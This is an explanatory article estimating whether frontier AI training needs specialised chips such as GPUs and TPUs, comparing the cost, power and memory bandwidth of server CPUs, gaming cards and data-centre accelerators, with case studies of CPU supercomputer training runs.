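# Whether scaling AI requires AI-specialised hardware such as GPUs and TPUs

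## What the question asks and what makes a chip AI-specialised

Companies train large AI models on chips designed or adapted for matrix multiplication. These AI-specialised chips (also "AI chips" or "accelerators") include Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Most of the world's computers run on commodity hardware, which is sold in volume for general use. Every server and desktop has a central processing unit (CPU) for general work, and many desktops also have a consumer GPU, a graphics card for gaming. CPUs and consumer GPUs differ so much that conclusions about one are little evidence about the other.

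Governments care whether AI could do without specialised chips because some of them try to steer AI by controlling who gets those chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that chips are suited to this kind of control because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas people can easily share data, algorithms and trained models. But restricting AI chips restricts AI only to the extent that other chips cannot do the same work. The question also matters to companies. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reported that company leaders consistently name manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the bottleneck in their plans to expand computing power.

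The usual reference for the assumption is *AI Chips*, which Saif Khan and Alexander Mann wrote in 2020 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They estimated that AI chips beat CPUs by a factor of tens to thousands in both speed and efficiency, whether the job is to train a model or to run one. They calculated that a thousandfold advantage equals 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. A thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, so 26 years implies one doubling every 2.6 years. At one doubling every two years, it would take 20 years. The estimate is loose, spanning two orders of magnitude, and it describes the chips of 2020.

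Nearly all leading research runs on specialised chips, but that could be because researchers need them or because the chips and their software are what everyone already has. The second explanation gained some support in 2019, when SLIDE, a method for training sparse networks on CPUs, beat a data-centre GPU on certain tasks. Someone can take that explanation seriously and still expect that CPUs will probably not make a comeback. The open questions are how far CPUs lag behind specialised chips, on which kinds of network, and at what price.

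### What a training run computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A language model's input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its output is a probability for each possible next token.

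Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which a batch of examples goes through all the layers and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and finds each weight's gradient, which is how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The weight update moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

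Almost all of this is matrix multiplication. Let X be the inputs to one layer, with one row per token in the batch, and let W be the layer's weights. The forward pass computes Y = XW. In the backward pass, the layer receives a matrix G, which holds the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of Y. It uses G to compute the gradients of its own weights, XᵀG, and the gradients it passes to the layer below, GWᵀ. (The raised T means that rows and columns are swapped.) So each layer performs three matrix products of the same size, one forward and two backward. The non-linear function is applied only once to each output. The weight update takes a few operations per weight per batch, while the matrix products use every weight again for every token, so with a batch of a million tokens the update is a negligible share of the computation.

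Matrix products are also well suited to hardware design. CSET described the calculations in AI algorithms as "identical, predictable, independent". The multiplications in a matrix product don't depend on each other's results, software can fix their order in advance, and each number the chip fetches from memory is used in many of them.

### How much arithmetic a training run takes

The three products per layer lead directly to the usual rule of thumb for training compute. It applies to a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its weights on every token. One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single multiplication or addition, and each weight takes part in one of each per product. The forward pass therefore costs 2 FLOP per weight per token and the backward pass costs 4:

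training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A toy layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights. Training it on one token takes 12 FLOP in the forward pass and 24 in the backward pass, for a total of 36, or 6 FLOP × 6 weights × 1 token. Training a small language model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to each other, and this matters more as texts get longer. For networks that use only some of their weights on each token, the count should include only the weights in use.

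Frontier runs, the largest of their time, use far more compute. As of September 2026, Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps databases on AI models and hardware, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly four million times the compute of the billion-parameter model. Epoch AI separately estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100s (Nvidia's flagship data-centre GPU of 2022), or about 28,000 years on a single H100, and cost $490 million.

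These numbers are uncertain because Epoch AI based them largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch described as often vague. An informal calculation in the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher figure, about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It assumes 300 megawatts' worth of chips running for three months at 40% of their peak speed, so it is a guess at what the company could have done with its hardware and deserves little weight.

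### How the chips differ

Much of a CPU's silicon is used for things other than arithmetic. A server CPU has dozens of powerful cores, sometimes more than a hundred, and each core has circuits that predict which way a program will branch, reorder its instructions and keep recent data close by. This design suits programs in which each step depends on the one before. CPUs can also multiply matrices, using instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once, and some recent server models contain small matrix units.

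A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units, and large groups of them carry out the same instruction on different data. Engineers built GPUs to compute the colours of millions of pixels at once. Sastry and colleagues trace the start of the deep learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of these graphics chips for training, so today's specialised chips grew out of a commodity one. Makers later added matrix units, which multiply small blocks of a matrix in one go, and support for less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further.

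Consumer and data-centre GPUs both have matrix units, but they differ more in their memory and their links to other chips. A data-centre GPU has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor, and fast direct links to other GPUs. A gaming card has less memory, of a cheaper and slower type, and usually exchanges data with other cards through a PC's ordinary slots. These differences make gaming cards hard to classify. CSET counted GPUs as a class among AI chips, while Sastry and colleagues reserved the term for "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases", which excludes gaming cards. The narrower usage fits the question better because it leaves open whether a mass-market card could replace a data-centre one.

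A TPU is more specialised than a GPU. It is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one class of task. At its centre is a systolic array, a large grid of units that each do one multiplication and one addition. In a common arrangement, the weights stay in place while the inputs enter at one edge and move from unit to unit. The partial sums also move through the grid, and the finished results come out at another edge. The chip can therefore use each number it fetches in a whole row of units before discarding it. According to IEEE's *AI Accelerators*, this flow reduces memory accesses and, for running trained models, uses less energy per operation than a GPU.

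Nvidia is not the only supplier of AI-specialised hardware. Amazon has its Trainium chips, AMD sells data-centre GPUs, and Huawei makes the Ascend series through its own manufacturing chain, after US export controls reduced its access to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI counts all of these as AI chips and puts Nvidia at about half of the units sold by late 2025, with Huawei at roughly 6% of that year's chips. Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a data centre full of Ascends, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that its capacity is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre. If Huawei closed that gap, it would show that Nvidia can be replaced, but not whether CPUs or gaming cards can replace specialised chips.

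### What "necessary" can mean

People who call AI chips necessary may mean that training without them is impossible, uneconomic or slower. All three claims appear in the summary of CSET's report. According to the summary, training with CPUs or older AI chips would cost "orders of magnitude more" and take substantially longer, and the added cost and delay would make it "virtually impossible" to stay at the frontier. AI algorithms can still run on CPUs, according to the same report.

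Training a model without AI-specialised hardware would be strictly impossible if no realistic amount of money and time were enough to do it. The mathematics does not rule it out, because a CPU can perform the same multiplications and additions and would arrive at equivalent weights, apart from rounding differences. The barrier would have to be physical: a model too big for the available memory, chips that cannot exchange results fast enough to work as one machine, or a training run that needs more processors than the world produces.

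"Uneconomic" is a weaker claim, and it depends on the buyer. It means that somebody could finish the run, but at a cost that nobody with access to AI chips would choose. The relevant measure is the cost of the computation, not the price of the chip. Epoch AI gives the release price of Nvidia's flagship as $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, yet the later chip performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A buyer who is shut out of the market for AI chips has to choose between an expensive run on CPUs and no run at all, so the decision depends on whether the model is worth the money.

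"Slower" means that a developer gets the same model later. This overlaps with "uneconomic", because a developer can often make up the lost time by buying more chips, if the chips can share the work efficiently.

Whether training on other hardware is uneconomic or impossible in practice depends on how much more it would cost. Take the $490 million estimate for Grok 4 and suppose, for illustration, that other hardware multiplied the bill by ten. The run would cost $4.9 billion. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year, so a company of that size could afford the run, though painfully. A thousandfold penalty would bring the bill for one model to $490 billion, or about twelve years of spending at the same rate. CSET's range of tens to thousands therefore covers both cases.

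### A fixed level of capability and a moving frontier

The developer's goal also matters. One possible goal is a fixed level of capability, such as a model as good as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A fixed goal gets easier to reach over time, because chips deliver more computation per dollar each year and better algorithms, as Sastry and colleagues point out, raise capabilities without raising the investment. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site in late 2025 could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Lee expected a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 a month at the end of 2027.

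Keeping up with the frontier is a much harder goal because the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found growth by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010 for notable AI models of all kinds. Most of that growth came from larger machines, which had passed 100,000 AI chips each by 2025.

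At this growth rate, a developer with less compute can match the leader's past training runs after a delay. If compute grows 5 times a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute can train today what the leader trained about 1.4 years ago, and a developer with a thousandth is about 4.3 years behind. These figures leave out improvements in algorithms. The delay stays constant only if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. A follower whose machines stay the same falls behind by another factor of five every year, whatever chips are in them. AI chips also drop out of frontier training within a few years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

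## Arithmetic: what ordinary processors cost for a large training run

The disadvantage of training without AI chips depends first on how much arithmetic the substitute chips do per second, per dollar and per joule. Server CPUs were very far behind AI chips on these measures around 2020. The gap has since shrunk considerably, mainly because CPU makers began building AI hardware into their CPUs.

### Where the speed comes from

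For every instruction, a processor must fetch it, decode it, check that the inputs are ready and collect them from registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic units, before doing any arithmetic. If the instruction multiplies only one pair of numbers, most of the energy goes into this preparation. A CPU's vector units spread that overhead over a row of numbers, for example sixteen at a time, and a matrix unit spreads it over two whole blocks of numbers.

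Working in blocks also reduces the number of fetches per operation. Multiplying two n × n blocks requires 2n² numbers and n³ multiply-adds (a multiplication, plus adding the result to a running sum). At n = 4 the unit reads 32 numbers and does 64 multiply-adds, or two per number. At n = 16 it reads 512 numbers and does 4,096, or eight per number. Larger blocks need less control and data movement per operation and let the designer give more of the chip's area to multipliers. Nvidia calls its matrix units tensor cores. The systolic array in a TPU applies the same idea to much larger blocks.

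Specialisation makes a matrix unit less flexible. It is useless for most ordinary programs, and it sits partly idle when the matrices are too small to fill it. This can happen in AI too. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many blocks of weights, so each weight matrix receives fewer tokens at a time. According to NHR PerfLab Seminar's *Why Matrix Processing* (2025), this shifts the work towards smaller matrix products, though less than one might expect.

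Low precision is the other big source of speed. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and a multiplier that combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other forms 24 × 24 = 576 small products. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which Google designed for neural networks, has 8 significant digits, so the multiplier forms only 64. Other parts of the chip shrink less, so halving the bits only roughly doubles the speed. Neural networks tolerate the rounding well. *Productivity meets Performance*, a 2022 paper on programming the CPU of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, observes that many digits of high-precision formats carry little or no information in deep learning. Long sums are an exception, because with 8 significant binary digits 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and a sum can stop growing while small terms are still being added. Matrix units for training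 therefore usually multiply in 16 bits and add up the products in 32.

Both tricks speed up arithmetic on a single chip. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, at over 300 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit matrix products and up to 20 for general 32-bit arithmetic, a factor of fifteen. (One teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second.) Shorter numbers account for roughly a factor of two, and matrix units for most of the rest.

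According to the same textbook, CPUs rarely exceeded 1 teraFLOP/s. But the best server CPUs of the time reached several teraFLOP/s, so the A100 was between 50 and 300 times as fast, well within CSET's range.

### Matrix units inside CPUs

Those CPUs had no matrix units. Intel's server CPUs have had them since 2023, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), according to the blog post *Intel AMX*. One AMX instruction can multiply a 16 × 32 block of 16-bit numbers by a 32 × 16 block. This takes 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 multiply-adds, or 16,384 FLOP, over 16 clock cycles, so each core does 1,024 FLOP per cycle. The vector units in the same core do 64 FLOP per cycle on 32-bit numbers, so AMX raised the peak by a factor of sixteen.

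In 2020, *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* asked whether scientific programs do enough matrix arithmetic to justify putting matrix units in general-purpose processors. Designers have since added them. The LX2, the CPU of a new Chinese supercomputer, has matrix units with about four times the theoretical speed of its vector units on 64-bit numbers, according to *Matrix-PIC* (2026). Intel and AMD have also drawn up a shared specification for AI operations on their CPUs. According to TechSpot, it is meant for smaller models and tasks that need a quick response, not to replace GPUs in large-scale training.

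CPU makers are not trying to win this market. But their chips now do a lot of matrix arithmetic, and we can work out what a frontier training run on them would cost.

### The bill for a frontier run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish a run of that size in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a machine would have to sustain about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

The table compares four chips, using the makers' published specifications for speed and power. The Xeon's peak speed is calculated as 128 cores × 1,024 FLOP per core per cycle × 2 billion cycles per second. Nvidia often advertises twice the speed shown here, but that figure assumes that half of the weights are zero, which is not the case in ordinary training.

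| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | Power (watts) | Price (dollars) | Peak gigaFLOP/s per dollar | Peak teraFLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P, server CPU | 262 | 500 | 12,460 | 21 | 0.52 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, consumer GPU | 210 | 575 | 1,999 | 105 | 0.36 |
| Nvidia B300, data-centre GPU | 2,250 | 1,100 | about 55,000 | 41 | 2.0 |
| Google Ironwood, TPU | 2,307 | not public | not public | – | – |

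The Xeon and gaming card prices are list prices, though shops have often charged more for the card. Nvidia has no list price for the B300, so its price is an estimate from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which found the B300 almost five times as expensive as top Intel and AMD processors of 2025. One of those processors was a Threadripper that AMD lists at $11,699. Google mostly rents out its TPUs, so only the speed in the TPU row is usable.

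No chip runs at its peak for a whole training run. Epoch AI's estimates of Grok 4's compute and chip-hours imply that each H100 averaged 565 teraFLOP/s, or 57% of its 16-bit peak. That seems high. xAI may have done part of the work in 8 bits, or one of the estimates may be off. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 35% on 12,288 GPUs. If every chip averages 40% of its peak, a figure between these two, the machine needs a combined peak of about 1.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

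| Chip | Number needed | Power (megawatts) | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | 552,000 | 276 | $6.9 billion |
| RTX 5090 | 691,000 | 397 | $1.4 billion |
| B300 | 64,000 | 71 | $3.5 billion |
| Ironwood | 63,000 | – | – |

On arithmetic alone, the CPU machine costs about twice as much as the data-centre GPUs and draws four times the power. That is expensive but far from impossible, since three months of Anthropic's compute spending would cover it, on Epoch AI's estimate. The result suggests that CPUs are uneconomic in the mild sense that nobody who can buy B300s would choose Xeons. They are also slower for the same money, because a developer who spends the same $3.5 billion on Xeons gets the finished model after about 195 days instead of 100.

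The purchase price overstates the cost of one run, because the owner can use the chips again. If they last four years, close to the median that Epoch AI found for frontier training, a 100-day run uses up about 7% of their life. That share of the purchase price is $470 million for the Xeons and $240 million for the B300s. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $53 million for the Xeons and $14 million for the B300s, so the CPU run still costs about twice as much.

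The true gap is probably wider. The B300's price includes its memory, while the Xeon's doesn't, and half a million Xeons need a lot of it. Data-centre GPUs and TPUs also run twice as fast if the developer trains in 8-bit floating point, which this Xeon's matrix units don't support. That alone would raise the price gap from a factor of two to four and the power gap from four to eight. The 40% figure for the CPU is also a guess, and at 20% the number of Xeons would double again. Multiplied together, these corrections bring the penalty to a factor of around ten, which is still at the bottom of CSET's range.

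The result also depends heavily on AMX. With only their vector units, the same Xeons would be sixteen times slower, and the run would require 8.8 million of them, 4.4 gigawatts and $110 billion. The money alone equals almost three years of Anthropic's spending at its late-2026 rate. A frontier run on CPUs without matrix units can therefore fairly be called impossible in practice, and the old assumption that CPUs are hopeless was reasonable when people first made it.

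The RTX 5090, a gaming card, does more arithmetic per dollar than anything else in the table, even though Nvidia runs its matrix units at half speed when they add up in 32 bits, as training normally requires. AI companies still pay many times more per chip for data-centre GPUs, partly because of their memory and links to other chips, which this calculation leaves out.

### A language model from Fugaku

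At least one large language model has been trained on a CPU supercomputer, which is stronger evidence of what CPUs can do than peak speeds on a datasheet. In May 2024 a Japanese team released Fugaku-LLM, which it had trained on Fugaku, a supercomputer at the research institute RIKEN. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each with one Fujitsu A64FX CPU.

Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 13,824 of Fugaku's nodes, using 380 billion tokens, about 60% of them Japanese. GPUs were scarce at the time, and the team wanted to show that Fugaku could do the job instead. Much of the effort went into adapting Megatron-DeepSpeed, a standard program for training language models on many GPUs, and rewriting the matrix multiplication and communication routines beneath it. Matrix multiplication became six times faster and communication three times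 faster. A sixfold gain from software alone suggests that the existing tools suited the machine poorly, so it would be risky to assume that CPUs will reach GPU-like utilisation from the start.

The model was decent for a Japanese model of its time. It averaged 5.5 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test scored out of ten, and scored 9.18 on the humanities and social sciences questions. Tokyo Tech called it the best open model that a Japanese team had trained on its own data. There were few such models, since most Japanese developers at the time started from foreign models and trained them further.

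Fugaku-LLM took about 3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. The example run is 17,000 times larger. The announcement gives neither the run's length nor its absolute speed, so its utilisation can't be calculated. *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021) gives one A64FX a peak of 12.3 teraFLOP/s in 16 bits. The 13,824 nodes therefore had a combined peak of 0.17 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second), and the run would have taken two days at that speed. About 76 B300s have the same peak.

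The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) noted that the team had used only 8.7% of Fugaku's nodes and suggested that the whole machine could train a model of perhaps 150 billion parameters on 4.37 trillion tokens. This estimate multiplies both parameters and tokens by 11.5, the ratio of the node counts. But training compute is proportional to the product of parameters and tokens, so the larger run needs 132 times the compute on 11.5 times the nodes and would take 11.5 times as long. The run needs 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives Fugaku's 16-bit peak as 2.1 exaFLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, the run would take 54 days, which is still feasible.

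The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take all of Fugaku about 19 years at 40% utilisation, and seven and a half years even at its full theoretical peak. The 40% figure is generous, because the A64FX has no matrix units and training partly in 32 bits would lower the peak. Fugaku was once the fastest supercomputer in the world, yet its peak for this kind of arithmetic equals that of about 930 B300s.

### BaGuaLu and its successors

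Chinese work has reached a larger scale but produced less in the way of finished models. *BaGuaLu* (Ma, He et al., 2022) describes a training system for the new Sunway supercomputer, whose processors are Chinese-designed CPUs with 390 cores each. The system ran a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters on about 96,000 nodes at just over 1 exaFLOP/s, and the paper shows that a model with 174 trillion parameters would fit on the machine.

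Because the model is a mixture of experts, it needs far less compute than these parameter counts suggest. More importantly, the group measured how fast the machine got through training steps, which doesn't require training a model to the end. The result was a throughput figure rather than a model whose quality could be compared with others. Fugaku-LLM is about a thousand times smaller, but it is better evidence that CPU training works because people can download and test it.

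The flame-simulation paper lists a 16-bit peak of 55.3 teraFLOP/s for each Sunway CPU, so 96,000 of them have a combined peak of 5.3 exaFLOP/s. BaGuaLu reached about 19% of that, roughly half the utilisation that the cost calculation assumed for the Xeon, though on a very different chip and at a very large scale.

The successor, *BaGuaLu-2*, runs on GPUs. Jidong Zhai, a senior researcher who also worked on the original project, and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. They reached 2.01 exaFLOP/s, twice the speed of the Sunway run, with about an eighth as many processors. Each GPU did 164 teraFLOP/s of useful work, compared with about 10 for each Sunway CPU. The new paper is also a throughput test and reports no finished model. It doesn't explain the change of hardware, but the change gives no reason to think the group considered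 CPUs the better option.

China's newest CPU supercomputer is a more serious candidate. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, ranked first in the TOP500 in June 2026 without any GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that it kept the position in November. The ranking is based on a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for science but very little for AI. On that benchmark, LineShine does well on energy efficiency too. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) gives it 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt, against 61 for El Capitan, the American machine with AMD accelerators that it displaced.

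On a related benchmark that does much of its arithmetic at lower precision, LineShine reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s and came fourth, behind three machines that it beats in 64-bit arithmetic. This was only 3.6 times its 64-bit result, a small gain that Tom's Hardware attributes largely to the lack of accelerators. A CPU that comes close to a GPU in the arithmetic physicists need can therefore still be much slower at the lower-precision arithmetic used for language models.

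The table shows how long these machines would take to complete the example run. The speeds are not strictly comparable, because LineShine's comes from a benchmark on which hardware runs faster than it does in real training.

| Machine | Processors | Speed (exaFLOP/s) | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, whole machine | 158,976 CPUs | 0.84, at an assumed 40% of peak | 19 years |
| Sunway, as in BaGuaLu | about 96,000 CPUs | 1.0, measured in training | 16 years |
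| GPU cluster, as in BaGuaLu-2 | 12,288 GPUs | 2.01, measured in training | 8 years |
| LineShine | more than 40,000 CPUs | 7.92, measured in a benchmark | 2 years |

The GPU cluster would take eight years because it is far too small for a frontier run, even though it consists entirely of AI-specialised chips. The long times for Fugaku and Sunway are therefore partly a matter of size. LineShine could finish in about two years at best, which would have seemed out of reach for a CPU machine when CSET wrote its report. At the growth rate that Epoch AI found, frontier runs would be about 25 times larger after two years.

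It is unclear whether anyone has trained a large language model on LineShine. Maruccia (2026), in *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, lists language-model training among its current uses but names no model. The evidence is firmer for scientific models. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) measured training on both LineShine and a Chinese machine with GPU-type accelerators, using networks that predict the forces between atoms. The LineShine tests used PyTorch, the most common software for AI research, which suggests that the software barrier is lower than it was on Fugaku. However, those networks are small compared with language models and make different demands on a machine.

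### Whether supercomputer CPUs are commodity hardware

The A64FX is generally called a CPU, and the 2021 paper on Fugaku calls it "general-purpose". It runs ordinary programs and uses the same Arm instruction set as many commercial chips. But the same paper describes its internal design as original and optimised for supercomputing, with stacked high-bandwidth memory several times faster than a standard server's. *Productivity meets Performance* says that supercomputers are the chip's main use. The A64FX also supports 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, one of the two techniques that make AI chips fast, and *Productivity meets Performance* describes it as the first modern CPU for high-performance computing to do so.

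The LX2 is even less like an ordinary server CPU. It combines 304 cores, matrix units and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one package, and LineShine links its processors through a proprietary network. The Sunway CPU is also a custom design for one family of machines. None of these chips is commodity hardware, so someone who couldn't buy AI chips would find it no easier to buy 100,000 LX2s.

Fugaku-LLM and BaGuaLu therefore show that large-scale training doesn't need a GPU, but not that it can run on the servers in an ordinary data centre. A country with its own processor industry can build a CPU that trains language models, as Japan and China have done, but it does so by adding fast memory, special links and (in the LX2) matrix units, which are most of what distinguishes an AI chip from an ordinary processor. The supercomputing researchers Dongarra, Hoefler and Matsuoka address the question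 in *Do We Still Need GPUs?* (2026), which is cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). Their subtitle refers to "Matrix-Enhanced CPUs", so the CPUs in question are already partly specialised.

The Xeon is a better test of the commodity case, because companies buy it in volume for databases and web services, and it comes with matrix units even if the buyer has no interest in AI. But there is less evidence for the $6.9 billion estimate, which rests on a datasheet and an assumed utilisation, and none of the supercomputer runs above used a chip of this kind.

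## Memory bandwidth: why fast arithmetic needs fast memory

The $6.9 billion estimate for a frontier run on Xeons assumes that the chips average 40% of their peak speed, which they can do only if memory supplies numbers fast enough. A model's weights sit in memory chips outside the processor, and arithmetic units that finish before the next numbers arrive have to wait. In dense training, CPUs mostly avoid long waits, even though ordinary server memory is much slower than the memory on an AI chip. They do spend most of their time waiting when generating text or running sparse methods that look up scattered weights.

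### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the effect of memory with the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP per second) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte moved. The maximum speed a program can reach rises with its arithmetic intensity up to the chip's balance point, which is the chip's peak speed divided by its bandwidth, and then stays flat. Nvidia lists the H100 at 989 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic and 3.35 terabytes per second, so its balance point is about 295 FLOP per byte. Programs with a lower intensity leave some of the arithmetic units idle.

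Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds, or 2n³ FLOP. The chip has to read both matrices and write the result, moving 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes in a 16-bit format. The intensity is therefore 2n³ / 6n² = n/3 FLOP per byte. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) counts memory traffic the same way and notes that this assumes an ideal cache (the fast memory on the chip), so a real chip moves somewhat more data.

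Intensity reaches the H100's balance point when n is about 885. Layers in large language models are typically much wider than this, at around 10,000 according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. At n = 10,000, the intensity is 3,333 FLOP per byte, eleven times the balance point.

CPUs with matrix units need about as much reuse as GPUs. In *KTransformers*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured 220 GB/s of memory bandwidth on a 36-core Intel server chip with a theoretical matrix peak of 73.7 teraFLOP/s, which puts its balance point at 335 operations per byte. The larger Xeon 6980P reaches 614 GB/s with standard memory, so its balance point is 427 and it needs n of about 1,300. Server CPUs without matrix units need much less reuse, with a balance point of around 50 according to Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU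 Hybrid Design*. Intel's AMX matrix units speed up 16-bit arithmetic by a factor of eight, based on figures in *CoX-MoE* (2026), but they don't speed up memory, so CPUs depend more on reuse as their matrix arithmetic gets faster.

Real layers multiply a square weight matrix by a batch of tokens. For b tokens and a d × d matrix in 16 bits, the intensity is bd / (d + 2b). When b is much smaller than d, this is roughly b, because the chip reads each two-byte weight once and does two operations with it per token. The table gives the attainable speed for d = 8,192.

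| Tokens in the batch | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | H100 (teraFLOP/s) | Xeon 6980P (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 63 | 211 | 39 |
| 512 | 455 | 989 (peak) | 262 (peak) |
| 8,192 | 2,731 | 989 (peak) | 262 (peak) |

Training batches run to a million tokens or more, so arithmetic limits both chips, and the Xeon is 3.8 times slower than the H100. With a single token, memory is the limit and the Xeon is 5.5 times slower. The gap grows only modestly because memory also slows the H100, which runs at 0.3% of its peak with a single token.

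Splitting a large training run across chips narrows the CPU's margin, because each chip gets a piece of the matrices and smaller pieces have lower intensity. The example run needs nearly nine times as many Xeons as B300s. If each chip gets a cube-shaped share of the work, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found to be the most economical shape, a Xeon's cube has sides half as long as a B300's and half the intensity. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect data movement to start noticeably lowering utilisation on H100s at about 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times the size of the Grok 4 run. Xeons would presumably reach that point in smaller runs.

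Software is the more immediate problem. When Chen and colleagues used PyTorch to run the expert layers of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on their Intel chip, the matrix units reached 5.4 teraFLOP/s, or 7% of their peak. They attribute this mainly to how the software laid out the weights in memory. Their own hand-tuned code reached 21.3 teraFLOP/s, or 29%. These were tests of running a model, and dense training may be more efficient because its matrices are bigger. Even so, 40% of peak looks optimistic for a Xeon. The frontier run would need $9.5 billion worth of Xeons at 29%, and nearly $38 billion worth at 7%.

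### Where memory is the limit

Generating text is the extreme case of low arithmetic intensity. A language model can't start on a token until it has produced the previous one, so for a single user the batch contains one token. The chip reads each active weight from memory and does only two operations with it.

Scattered lookups are at least as bad. If a sparse method picks out a few hundred rows of a weight matrix for one training example, and the weights are 32-bit, the chip does two operations for every four bytes. At that intensity of 0.5, the Xeon can't exceed 0.3 teraFLOP/s, about a thousandth of its peak. Weights scattered singly are worse, because server CPUs fetch memory in 64-byte blocks, so a program that needs one four-byte number discards the other sixty bytes. Sparse training on CPUs with SLIDE has this problem. A method that skips 99% of the arithmetic can still be slow if the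 remaining 1% needs data from random places in memory.

### Three kinds of memory

AI chips use HBM, gaming cards use graphics memory (GDDR), and servers use ordinary memory modules (DDR5). The table uses the makers' specifications and the prices from the earlier cost calculation, plus Epoch AI's figure of $34,000 for the H100. The Xeon's price excludes memory.

| Chip | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Balance point (FLOP per byte) | Bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) |
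|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | DDR5 | up to 3,000 | 614 | 427 | 49 |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | 32 | 1,792 | 117 | 896 |
| H100 | HBM3 | 80 | 3,350 | 295 | 99 |
| B300 | HBM3e | 288 | 8,000 | 281 | 145 |
| Ironwood | HBM3e | 192 | 7,400 | 312 | – |

HBM is fast because thousands of wires connect it to the processor, while server memory sits on separate modules across the circuit board. The Xeon's bandwidth per dollar looks particularly poor because most of its price pays for cores, whereas bandwidth depends on the number of memory channels. Cheaper server chips often have just as many channels. Wang, Hou and colleagues used AMD processors they call "value-tier", with the same 614 GB/s each.

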